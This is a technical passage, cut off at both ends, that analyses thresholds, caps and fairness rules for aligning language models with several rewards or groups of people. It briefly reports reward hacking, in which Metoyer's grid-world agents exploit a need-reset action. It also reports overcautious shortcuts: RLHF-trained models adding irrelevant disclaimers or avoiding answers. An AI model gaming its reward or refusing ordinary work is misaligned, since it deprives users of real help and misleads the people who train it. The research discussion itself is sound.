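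In the three-group example, suppose C's reward is three points lower for every response. The response C likes is then worth −1 to C and the other is worth −3, and clipping raises both to 0. C's preference is as strong as before, but its clipped reward is the same for both responses, so it no longer affects which one training favors. Clipping at the bottom therefore removes a group's influence on training when its scores are lowest, whereas a cap does so only when its scores are high.

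With squared shortfalls and unclipped rewards, by contrast, a group's weight in the next round increases the further it is below its target, even if its reward is negative. In this example, with a common target of 2, C's shortfall at x = 0 would be 5, and the next policy would be trained entirely for C.

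## SITAlign: thresholds applied while the model generates text

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) introduces SITAlign, which applies thresholds while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. The developer picks one primary reward to maximize and sets a minimum for each of the others. Projection optimization, by contrast, needs a trained policy for each reward before a developer can adjust the target. The published tests of SITAlign use reward dimensions such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not groups of people.

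SITAlign stands for satisficing inference-time alignment. Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956 to explain how people who lack the information or computing power to find the best option look through the alternatives and take the first one that is good enough. SITAlign applies this "good enough" standard only to the other rewards and still maximizes the primary one. Mathematically, this is a floor-constrained problem like the one Eaton and colleagues studied, except that SITAlign solves it again for every word.

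### Choosing each token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, together called the state s, it assigns a probability to each possible next token z. SITAlign replaces these probabilities with the distribution π that maximizes

E[Q₁(s, z)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[Q_i(s, z)] ≥ f_i for every other reward i.

Here Q_i(s, z) is the i-th reward that the finished response can be expected to receive if z comes next, and f_i is that reward's threshold. The solution has the same exponential form as in training:

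π(z) is proportional to π_ref(z) · exp((Q₁ + Σ λ_i Q_i)/τ).

Suppose the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens. The first has an expected helpfulness of 2 and an expected harmlessness of −14, and the second has 1 and −11. With τ = 1 and no threshold, the second token gets a probability of 27%, and expected harmlessness is −13.2. Meeting a harmlessness threshold of −12 requires raising the second token's probability to 67%, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.56.

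Reward models score complete responses, so SITAlign has to estimate Q. At each step, it takes ten candidate tokens, uses an already trained model to complete the response after each one, and scores the results. Even with one completion per candidate, a 100-token answer requires 1,000 trial completions. The basic version also uses a separate model to write completions for each reward, but Chehade and colleagues describe a variant that reweights completions from a single model. The method avoids new training only if suitable models already exist.

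### Multipliers in one step

The best multipliers minimize essentially the same function that Huang and colleagues minimize once, before training:

τ · ln E_ref[exp((Q₁ + Σ λ_i Q_i)/τ)] − Σ λ_i f_i.

Chehade and colleagues consider a repeated search too slow to run at every token, so they replace the function with a quadratic approximation, whose lowest point a single formula gives. For one threshold and τ = 1, the formula is

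λ = max(0, (f − E[Q]) / E[Q²]),

where Q belongs to the constrained reward and the averages run over the reference model's next tokens.

This formula can be very inaccurate. Its derivation approximates the expression inside the logarithm instead of the logarithm itself, and it starts from a point where even the primary reward has no weight. In the two-token example, the formula gives a multiplier of 0.003 instead of 0.56, which leaves the second token at 27%. The multiplier is small because the scores are far from zero, which makes E[Q²] large. The result therefore depends on where the reward's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 14 to both harmlessness scores and to the threshold changes nothing about the choice but raises the multiplier to 0.11.

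Approximating the logarithm, with the primary reward included, gives 0.67 in either case. The second token then gets 74%, slightly more than it needs.

SITAlign may not need a one-step formula. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, apply maximin during generation and refine the weights over several rounds at each step. Scoring the candidates takes the most compute, but it happens only once per step because the scores don't depend on the weights. The later rounds are simple arithmetic. SITAlign could do the same with its ten scored candidates. Son and colleagues also save time by choosing among blocks of several tokens.

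Another option is to calibrate the multiplier in advance, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, using a small set of prompts and a binary search. They show that this multiplier solves the constrained problem for methods that sample several complete responses and keep the best one. They call using it a heuristic for methods that choose one token at a time.

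### What the bounds guarantee

Chehade and colleagues prove two bounds on how far SITAlign can fall short of the ideal decoder. Both bounds apply to the gap in the Lagrangian, which can be small even when the thresholds aren't met. In the three-group example, with total reward as the primary reward, a floor of 1 for C and a multiplier of 9, the Lagrangian without a drift penalty is 11 for every value of x. A policy that gives C nothing therefore has a gap of zero.

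One bound assumes the multipliers are exactly right. It grows with the distance between the ideal policy and the reference model, so it is most informative when the two are close.

The other bound covers the error from approximating the multipliers. It is proportional to Λ, the multipliers' maximum size, and the proof assumes only that the error is no larger than Λ. This assumption would hold even if SITAlign set every multiplier to zero, so the bound provides no evidence that the one-step formula is accurate.

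To keep Λ finite, Chehade and colleagues assume that some policy exceeds all the thresholds. Their limit on Λ grows as the margin shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest for a group that can barely reach its threshold. To bound the drift from the reference model, they also assume that rewards lie between zero and some maximum. The harmlessness scores in their experiments run from −36 to 0. Adding 36 to every score would satisfy the assumption, but it would turn a threshold of −12 into 24 and loosen the bound on drift, which also grows with the largest threshold.

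### How −12 became the harmlessness threshold

Chehade and colleagues tested whether a reward stops mattering much above some level. They took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set for safety training, and had the model Zephyr-7B-β write 20 responses to each. A reward model scored the responses for harmlessness. They then split the score range from −36 to 0 into six equal bins, put the same number of responses in each, and had GPT-4 judge which responses were harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and exceeded 90% among responses that scored −12 or higher.

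This links −12 to a judgment about actual responses, which gives the threshold a meaning that a reward number alone lacks. But GPT-4 made that judgment, and up to a tenth of the responses above the threshold were still harmful. That share would differ in ordinary use if the scores were not spread evenly over the bins. The reward's zero point is also arbitrary for each prompt, so −12 need not mean the same thing for every prompt.

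A developer could run the same test for a group of people by asking them which responses are acceptable and finding the score above which most of them accept a response. This threshold would apply only to the reward model used in the test, so the developer would have to repeat the test after refitting that model.

### Results with reward dimensions

Chehade and colleagues tested SITAlign on three tasks, each with a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023.

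| Data set | Model | Primary reward | Reward with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humor |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of the unmodified model. The win-tie rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the method's response at least as good. The main competing method was multi-objective decoding (MOD), from 2024, which maximizes a weighted combination of the rewards.

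SITAlign beat MOD's win-tie rate for helpfulness by a margin of 22.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF and by about 10% in the humor task. MOD did better on the rewards with thresholds, which were harmlessness and humor respectively. SITAlign is designed to make this trade, giving up harmlessness or humor beyond the threshold to gain helpfulness. But the same pattern would appear if SITAlign's multipliers were too small, and MOD might close part of the helpfulness gap if its weights favoured helpfulness more.

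It is also unclear how often responses met the thresholds. Chehade and colleagues set each constraint at a 50% win-tie rate on the reward in question, which corresponded to scores of −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humor. At that rate, GPT-4 rated half of the responses as worse on that reward than the unmodified model's. The paper does not report the share of responses that scored above −12, which would be a more direct test.

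Raising the threshold lowered the helpfulness rate and slightly increased the rate for the constrained reward, which eventually levelled off. Chehade and colleagues take this as evidence that a threshold is enough. The levelling off could also mean that none of the ten candidate tokens led to a higher constrained reward, in which case the threshold was out of reach.

Using GPT-4 as the judge adds some uncertainty, because a judge of this kind partly measures overall quality. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate responses from several methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate reward models. GPT-4 did distinguish the two rewards to some extent in the SITAlign tests, where MOD scored higher on one and lower on the other.

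Other work casts doubt on the benefits of steering models token by token. Chittepu and colleagues tested three such methods, not including SITAlign, on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. As scored by reward models, all three were less helpful than the original model, and Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, had the best overall trade-off. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that plain controlled decoding, the approach SITAlign extends, did not improve Llama3-8B-Instruct even after changes to the reward model, the reward's strength and the amount of data.

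### Thresholds for groups of people

If each reward belongs to a group, the developer has to decide whose reward is primary. In the three-group example with a floor of 1 for everyone, making the total, A, or B primary gives C 50% of the adjustment (x = 0.5) and produces rewards of (5, 5, 1). Making C primary raises its share to 90% (x = 0.9) and produces rewards of (1, 1, 1.8). Helpfulness is a natural primary goal for an assistant, but no group of people has an obvious claim to that position. Using the total avoids singling out a group, but the total depends on the units of every group's reward.

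The thresholds apply to average rewards. Suppose the next token decides which of the two responses in the three-group example the model will write. The exact solution meets C's floor by giving each token a probability of one half. Once the model samples the token that favours A and B, C's reward will be 0 whatever comes next, so its floor cannot be met. An exact solver would then raise C's multiplier without limit. If a later token could raise C's reward even slightly, the solver would choose that token however much it lowered the rewards of A and B. Token-level floors therefore need a cap on the multipliers or a penalty for relaxing the floors, even if the floors are feasible at the start.

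Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, showed that a model trained to meet a safety limit on average can still give many responses that exceed it. Safe RLHF brought a Llama3.2-3B model's average harm score to −6.92, well below the limit of 0, but only 76.74% of responses met the limit. Penalizing only the harmful responses, with no credit for very safe ones, raised this to 91.46%. SITAlign is less prone to this problem than methods that average over prompts during training. It applies its thresholds to each prompt separately, so a surplus on an easy prompt can't cancel a shortfall on a hard one, though different possible responses to the same prompt can still offset each other.

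A stricter approach applies the limit to every response. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, a decoder can keep each response's safety cost within a limit with probability one. When groups conflict, such a strict requirement may be impossible to meet, since neither response in the three-group example meets all three floors.

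SITAlign's clearest advantage is that a developer can change the thresholds for each user or context without training anything. Such changes can be almost instant. *Swiss-Knife*, a related system by Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), switches its objectives in 0.05 milliseconds. A provider could set a high floor for C when C's members are likely to read the answer and a low one otherwise. If the provider knows exactly who is reading, it can make that person's group primary instead, but the conflict between groups remains for text that everyone reads, such as a public summary.

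The number of groups is limited too. With several thresholds, the one-step formula inverts a matrix built from the candidate tokens' scores. With ten candidates, that matrix can't be inverted if there are more than ten groups. The formula also fails if two groups score every candidate identically, as A and B do.

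## Capped and flattened rewards: the Inada transformation and clipping

A developer can also build sufficiency into the rewards by making reward above some level count for less, or for nothing. Training then maximizes a plain sum of the adjusted rewards, so it needs no multipliers, target set or primary group. Researchers have tested this on reward dimensions such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or on a single reward, but not with groups of people who disagree. The three-group example is the best guide to how it would work for groups.

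### Hard caps

Under a hard cap c, maximizing the sum of the capped rewards min(V_g, c) minimizes the groups' total shortfall from c. Raising a group's reward by one unit adds one unit to the sum if the group stays below the cap, and nothing if it is already above. The slope of the sum in any group's reward is therefore at most one, however dissatisfied the group is. If the shortfalls are squared instead, the slope grows with the shortfall and has no such limit.

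In the three-group example, losses to A and B don't count while their rewards are above the cap. So for any cap c between the maximin value and 10, training raises x until the rewards of A and B fall to c, at x = 1 − c/10.

| Common cap | x | A and B, each | C | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A low common cap gives C a larger share than a high one, because A and B reach it sooner and their further gains no longer count. Although the rule is meant to limit an extreme group, such a group rarely reaches the cap, so the cap mostly reduces the influence of groups that are easy to please. As with any rule that minimizes total shortfall, C's share stays the same as C becomes harder to please, even if C gains almost nothing from it.

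Separate caps give the developer more control. If A and B have caps of 7.5, the capped sum is highest at x = 0.25, provided that C's cap is at least 0.5. A cap on C has an effect only if C can reach it. For example, with caps of 2 for A and B and 1 for C, C reaches its cap at x = 0.5. Every x from 0.5 to 0.8 then gives the same capped sum, so the developer needs another rule to choose x = 0.5, which is better for A and B than the higher values.

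One way to set separate caps is to cap each group's reward at the same fraction of its best possible value. Brodkey and colleagues similarly compare each group's welfare with its own best feasible outcome, though they do not use this as a cap. At a fraction of one half, the caps in the example are 5, 5 and 1, and all three groups reach them at x = 0.5. The unit of C's reward no longer matters, because multiplying the reward by five also multiplies its cap by five. But C keeps half of the adjustment even if its best possible reward is tiny.

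### Capping responses or capping averages

Suppose half of the responses a group receives are worth 10 to it and the other half are worth 0, for an average of 5. A cap of 5 on each response lowers the group's score to 2.5, because the 10s count as 5s, while a cap of 5 on the group's average leaves the score at 5.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studies this distinction for agents with several objectives. It calls the average of transformed outcomes the expected scalarized return, and the transformed average the scalarized expected return. In one small example, the transformation adds the logarithms of two rewards, which ranks outcomes by the product of the rewards. Two actions each have a product of 9, and a third has a product of 16. Choosing between the first two at random gives average rewards with a product of 25. Transforming the averages therefore favors the random mixture,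 while transforming each outcome favors the third action.

Whether C gets anything can depend on whether rewards are capped before or after averaging. In the two-response version of the example, capping the reward for each response at c makes the first response worth 2 · min(10, c) to the three groups together and the second worth min(2, c). The first is worth more for every positive cap, so the best policy is always x = 0 and C gets nothing. With a cap of 2 or less, the comparison depends only on how many groups benefit from each response, and two benefit from the first while only C benefits from the second. Capping the averages at 2 instead gives C 80% of the adjustment.

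The two methods can agree if the model can also write a compromise, such as a response worth (5, 5, 1). With a cap of 5 on each response, the compromise scores 11, while the extreme responses score 10 and 2. The best policy then gives everyone the same rewards as the best policy under a cap of 5 on the averages.

Capping the reward for each response is simpler than capping each group's average reward, because a developer only has to change the reward model's output before ordinary training. Capping averages requires keeping a running estimate of every group's reward and, like a floor on averages, lets good responses make up for bad ones.

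*DecompRL* (2026) describes a similar effect in training models to write code. Applying a concave function, one that flattens as it rises, to a model's success rate on a single problem doesn't change which policy is best for that problem. But across many problems, it shifts effort toward those with low success rates. Flattening each group's average would also shift effort toward badly served groups, but unlike separate coding problems, the groups may want conflicting answers to the same prompt.

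### How the Inada transformation works

A hard cap makes a group's influence disappear abruptly. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) proposed a more gradual version in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. It is based on the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe the benefit of a good such as bread. More bread always helps, but each extra piece helps less. The benefit of another piece is almost zero for someone with plenty and unlimited for someone with none.

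Their transformation has three settings: a threshold τ, a penalty slope β below it and a curvature γ above it. Here τ is a level of reward, not the strength of the drift penalty. A reward r becomes

- β(r − τ), if r is at or below τ;
- ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), if r is above τ.

If γ = 1, the second line becomes ln(r − τ + 1). Below the threshold, each unit of reward counts β times. Just above it, a unit counts once, and this weight falls as (r − τ + 1)^(−γ) as r increases. With γ = 1, the transformation has a slope of one fifth for a group whose reward is 4 above the threshold.

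Setting β = 1 and γ = 0 leaves the reward unchanged apart from a constant. With β = 1, the transformation approaches a hard cap at τ as γ increases. Despite its name, the transformation doesn't meet the last Inada condition, because its slope at very low rewards is β instead of growing without limit. This bounded slope helps with extreme groups because it limits how much weight any group can get.

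Suppose a developer applies the transformation to the group rewards V_g in the three-group example, with τ = 1 and γ = 1. For x below 0.5, the sum is

2 ln(10(1−x)) + β(2x − 1),

and it changes with x at a rate of 2β − 2/(1−x). With β = 1, this rate is never positive, so the best policy is x = 0 and C gets nothing. Between β = 1 and β = 2, the best policy is x = 1 − 1/β. For example, β = 4/3 gives x = 0.25, with rewards of (7.5, 7.5, 0.5). At β = 2, C exactly reaches the threshold at x = 0.5. A larger β changes nothing, because C's slope drops to 1 above the threshold and A and B would lose too much.

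The three groups cannot all reach a threshold of 2. The best policy is then x = 0.9 − 1/β until x reaches 0.8. With β = 2, x is 0.4 and the rewards are (6, 6, 0.8). With β = 10, x is 0.8 and the rewards are (2, 2, 1.6), the same as under a hard cap of 2. Raising β further does not change x, because a larger x would push A and B below the threshold, where their losses would also count β times.

The next table shows C's share of the adjustment as C becomes harder to please, with τ = 1 and γ = 1.

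| C's best possible reward | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 2, C's share falls steadily as C becomes harder to please, much as it does with a relaxed floor. With β = 10, C's share first rises, as it does with a hard floor. Once bringing C to the threshold requires a larger trade-off than the transformation allows, C's share falls gradually to zero.

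These results depend on transforming averages, whereas Maura-Rivero and colleagues transform the reward of each response. In the two-response version, with τ = 1 and γ = 1, the first response then scores about 4.6 − β and the second about 0.7 − 2β. Raising β hurts C because it penalizes the second response for leaving two groups below the threshold and the first for leaving only one. If the compromise worth (5, 5, 1) is available, it scores 3.2 and becomes the best response once β exceeds about 1.4. Transforming individual responses can therefore help C only if a single response is acceptable to everyone.

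### The Gemma experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the transformation on Gemma 2B, a small language model, using reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added it to the helpfulness reward. They used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, to compare the trained model's responses with those of a baseline trained on the sum of the two untransformed rewards.

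The researchers tried 24 combinations of settings and chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, which had the highest average win rate on separate validation prompts. The table shows results on the test prompts for this setting and some of the others. The win rates exclude ties.

| β | γ | τ | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Ties on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 55% |
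| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 82% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 41% |

With the chosen setting, the model became more harmless without becoming less helpful. The harmlessness gain is smaller than the win rate of 0.75 suggests, because that rate excludes ties, which made up 55% of the comparisons. The judge preferred the new model in about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and the baseline in about 11%. The baseline had also learned to add irrelevant disclaimers, such as saying it was not a doctor in reply to a question about culture. The new model didn't do this in the published examples.

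The results provide little evidence on whether flattening helps. Removing the flattening above the threshold (γ = 0) lowered the harmlessness win rate to 0.65 but raised the helpfulness win rate to 0.60. If ties count as half a win, the average of the two measures is slightly higher without flattening (0.58 versus 0.565). Most of the benefit may therefore come from the steeper penalty below the threshold, which is closer to a floor than to a cap.

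Removing the steeper penalty (β = 1) reduced the helpfulness win rate to 0.07, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that this model often avoided answering. This is surprising because with β = 1 and γ = 1, harmlessness never counts for more than in the baseline, and above the threshold it counts for less. If training worked perfectly and there were no drift penalty, the model's helpfulness reward could not fall. The drop therefore suggests a problem with training or with the reward models.

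Results at other settings support this suspicion. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the transformation only subtracts τ from every reward, which can't change the best policy. But the harmlessness win rate on the validation prompts ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 across four values of τ. Raising β from 2 to 3 also made the model much less harmless in two cases in the table, although a higher β increases the penalty for harmful responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.01, but that is roughly the sampling error from 2,000 test prompts alone, so the standard errors don't seem to include variation between training runs.

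The experiment also gives little guidance on choosing a threshold. The chosen τ was 0, which is also its value when the transformation does nothing, and the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe how to select τ better as an important question for future work.

If a developer transformed only C's average, with τ = 1, the rewards of A and B would keep their full slopes. C would then get none of the adjustment with β below 10 and half of it with β above 10. The compromises in the example are gradual because the transformation also flattens the rewards of A and B.

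### The log-sigmoid transformation

An earlier method ties the threshold to an actual response. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace a response's reward r with

ln σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. The arbitrary zero cancels, as it does when a floor is a margin over the reference model.

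The transformation is a smooth version of a hard cap. Its slope is close to 1 far below the reference, exactly one half at the reference, and close to zero far above it. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

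Adding transformed rewards also favours responses that do well on every dimension. For example, a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same raw reward sum as one that does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The transformed sum makes the balanced response about 1.8 times as likely relative to the other. If judgments on the two dimensions are independent for a given response, the transformed sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats both references.

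Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on the same public helpfulness and harmlessness data that Maura-Rivero and colleagues later used. For harmlessness alone, they used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of rewards among the starting model's responses. The transformed rewards gave higher win rates than the raw ones at every level of drift from the starting model. They also reduced shortcuts, such as formatting every answer as a list or telling users to consult a professional.

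Both parts of the formula mattered. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since it only shifts the reward's zero point. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 gave worse results than the raw reward, because a fixed reference can be too high for one prompt and too low for another.

Wang and colleagues note that a lower reference for one reward makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other. A low common cap has the same effect in the three-group example. When the log-sigmoid is applied to group averages, a common reference of 2 gives x = 0.54, a reference of 5 gives 0.28, and a reference of 10 gives 0. C's share is smaller than under a hard cap of 2 because A and B still count a little above the reference. If C's best possible reward falls from 2 to 0.5, x falls from 0.54 to 0.42 with the reference of 2. The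 log-sigmoid therefore limits C's share without suddenly cutting C off.

### Caps against reward hacking

Many developers limit rewards for a different reason, to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several limits on a single reward with the two-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B. Capping each response's reward at a fixed maximum, such as 5, reduced hacking, and lower caps reduced it more.

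Their preferred method, PAR, uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, so every reward lies between 0 and 1. After one pass through the training data, the PAR-trained model's responses beat the starting model's in 70.8% of comparisons, adjusted for length. The log-sigmoid transformation reached 47.6%, and the unmodified reward 0.1%. A method that clipped rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average scored 0.0%, and its upper limit probably rose with the scores instead of acting as a fixed cap.

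The poor log-sigmoid result contrasts with the earlier experiments. One possible reason is that log-sigmoid rewards have no lower limit, and Fu and colleagues argue that very large positive or negative rewards make training unstable. PAR does not always outperform the unmodified reward. With Qwen3-4B-Base and the GRPO training method, the unmodified reward finished with a win rate of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for PAR.

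PAR would be a poor choice for protecting a badly served group. Its curve is steepest at the reference and flattens in both directions. For a response 5 below the reference, the slope is less than 3% of its maximum, whereas the log-sigmoid's slope there is still 0.99. A group far below its reference would therefore have almost no influence on training, much like a group whose rewards are clipped at zero, as in Xiong and Singh's tests. A cap only requires a limit at the top, so a developer who wants to help the worst-served group should avoid flattening the bottom.

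Capping a reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop pursuing it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to open a locked door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents also received a reward for satisfying simulated needs, capped at a fixed total per episode. When Metoyer added an action that reset those needs directly, only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The cap was low enough that solving the task still yielded more reward on every layout checked, so the failure came from the learning algorithm, not the reward's optimum. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, every run learned the task. The experiment doesn't involve language models or groups, but it weakens the claim that a bounded reward is safe simply because gaming it yields little.

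### Weights that shrink as a reward fills up

A developer can also flatten average rewards during training by reducing each reward's weight as its average rises. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models trained on correctness, length and format. Its method, SA-MRPO, measures how far each reward's average has moved from its lower bound to its upper bound, as a fraction s, and multiplies the reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, so the weight is zero when the average reaches the upper bound.

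On mathematics problems, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO, which keeps the weights fixed, in 12 of 15 comparisons. It exceeded the length limit more often than GDPO in 10 comparisons, but never in more than 1.7% of answers. Each configuration had only one training run.

The method also standardizes each reward across the responses to a prompt, so the reward's scale doesn't matter. In the two-response version of the three-group example, all three groups therefore have equal influence before weighting. If the upper bounds are each group's own best reward and γ = 1, A and B favor the first response with a combined weight of 2x, and C favors the second with a weight of 1 − x. These weights balance at x = 1/3 whatever C's best possible reward is, which gives rewards of (6.67, 6.67, 0.67) in this example.

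Using the same upper bound for every group avoids the extra work of finding each group's best reward. But with a bound of 10 for everyone, C's fraction s can't exceed 0.2, so C keeps most of its weight and x rises to 0.45. As C's best possible reward approaches zero, x approaches 0.5. Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that training may not be able to close the gap between a reward's average and its upper bound. For an extreme group, the gap never closes, so the group's weight hardly falls, although it can't rise above its starting value as it can under maximin.

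## The Hooker–Williams rule: maximin until it costs too much

Floors and caps usually set a level of reward in advance. *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model* (Hooker and Williams, 2012) instead proposes a rule based on gaps in utility. The rule follows maximin until helping the worst-off would take too much utility from everyone else, and then maximizes total utility. Hooker and Williams had health care particularly in mind, where expensive treatment for a few gravely ill patients can use up money that would help thousands of others. The groups in this operations research literature are people, such as patients with the same disease, but their utilities are years of life or travel distances rather than learned rewards.

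### The formula

For two people with utilities u₁ and u₂, the score is

- u₁ + u₂, if the utilities differ by Δ or more;
- 2 · min(u₁, u₂) + Δ, if they differ by less.

The extra Δ in the second line keeps the score from jumping where the two cases meet. Williams and Cookson proposed this version in 2000, and Hooker and Williams extended it to any number of people. For n groups with rewards V_g, the lowest of which is V_min, the score is

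(n − 1)Δ + Σ max{V_g − Δ, V_min}.

In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2020) write the same function as (n − 1)Δ + n · V_min + Σ max{0, V_g − V_min − Δ}.

The rule counts a group at its own reward, apart from a constant, if that reward is more than Δ above the lowest group's reward, V_min. It counts a group within Δ of V_min as if it had only V_min. If three groups, including the worst-off, are within Δ of V_min, then V_min has a weight of three. The rule maximizes total reward when Δ is 0 and becomes maximin when Δ is large enough.

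### What Δ means

Health economists often measure utility in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. With Δ = 3, a patient whose prospects are within three QALYs of the worst-off patient's also counts as disadvantaged. Chen and Hooker see the practical meaning of Δ as the rule's main attraction. A decision maker can interpret a gap of three QALYs, whereas the weight in a mixture of average and worst-group reward has no meaning outside the formula.

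Δ is a gap between groups' rewards, whereas a floor is an absolute level. If every group's reward rises by 5 under every policy, the rule ranks the policies as before, but every group might now meet a floor that none met previously. The rule changes how it counts a group once that group is more than Δ above the worst-off, but the chosen policy can still leave the worst-off further behind than Δ.

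### Nothing between the extremes

In the three-group example, A and B are each 10 − 12x ahead of C as long as C is the worst off. If that gap is at least Δ, the score is the total reward, 20 − 18x. If the gap is smaller, each group is counted as having C's reward, and the score is 2Δ + 6x.

The score is 20 at x = 0, for any Δ up to 10, and 2Δ + 5 at the maximin solution, x = 5/6. The two scores are equal at Δ = 7.5. C gets nothing when Δ is below that value and five sixths of the adjustment when Δ is above it. With Δ = 7, for instance, the rule selects rewards of (10, 10, 0), which leaves a gap of 10.

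No value of Δ makes a policy between x = 0 and x = 5/6 optimal. In that range, the score is the larger of two straight lines, one falling and one rising, so it is highest at one of the ends. At Δ = 7.5, both ends score 20 and x = 0.25 scores 16.5. The optimal policy under a mixture of average and worst-group reward also jumps, but at its switching point the policies in between score the same as the ends, whereas here they score lower.

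A drift penalty doesn't remove the jump, though it did make the mixture's change gradual. With an evenly split reference model and τ = 9, x jumps from 0.12 to 0.66 as Δ passes about 5.7. The penalty pulls both solutions toward the middle, but the score still dips where the two lines cross.

If Δ is below 10, the rule stops helping C once C becomes hard enough to please. For example, if C's best possible reward falls from 2 to 1.5, the switching point rises from 7.5 to 8.04, so at Δ = 8, C's share of the adjustment drops from five sixths to none. If Δ is 10 or more, A and B are never far enough ahead to count separately, so the rule is the same as maximin however little C gains.

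Chen and Hooker also give a version that multiplies each group's term by its number of members, so the switching point depends on group size. If C has 1% of the people and A and B split the rest equally, the switching point is about 8.3 instead of 7.5. A small group then needs a larger Δ to get any help, but above the switching point it still gets the full maximin solution.

### Reversing the rule

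Turning the order around removes the jump. The section on fairness in Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, describes a second type of threshold rule, which maximizes the total until inequality becomes unacceptable and only then turns to maximin. Apart from a constant, we can write its score as

Σ min{V_g, V_min + Δ}.

The cap in this version moves with the worst-off group. Reward more than Δ above the lowest group's reward does not count, so widening the gap beyond Δ earns the optimizer nothing extra. In the three-group example, the score rises with x while the gap is larger than Δ and falls once the gap is smaller, so the best policy has a gap of exactly Δ, at x = (10 − Δ)/12. If Δ is 7, x is 0.25 and the rewards are (7.5, 7.5, 0.5).

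The table compares the two rules as C becomes harder to please.

| C's best possible reward | Hooker–Williams: Δ at which C starts to get help | Hooker–Williams: C's share above that Δ | Reversed rule, Δ = 7: C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.50 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 8.04 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 8.64 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 9.29 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The reversed rule limits C's share to 30% when Δ = 7, but C keeps nearly that much even if it gains almost nothing. A common cap has the same weakness. The original rule has the opposite weakness, since it can leave C with no share at all.

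### Disadvantaged groups that don't count

Chen and Hooker's main criticism is that the rule can ignore groups that are badly off but not the worst off. Suppose Δ = 3 and three people have utilities of 0, 1 and 3. The score is 6, the same as if they had 0, 0 and 0, or 0, 3 and 3, because everyone within Δ of the lowest counts as having 0. The second and third person could therefore lose everything without lowering the score.

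The rule can even penalize a transfer to someone worse off. Utilities of 0, 2 and 5 score 8. Moving one unit from the third person to the second gives 0, 3 and 4, which scores 7, because the rule counts the third person's loss but not the second person's gain. Chen and Hooker point out that an earlier survey wrongly said this could not happen. They prove the weaker property that the score never falls when everyone above some line gives up an equal amount and everyone below a lower line shares the proceeds equally.

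Their repair replaces the maximin part with leximax, which maximizes the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on. They do this in steps:

1. Maximize the Hooker–Williams score and fix the lowest utility at the value it takes.
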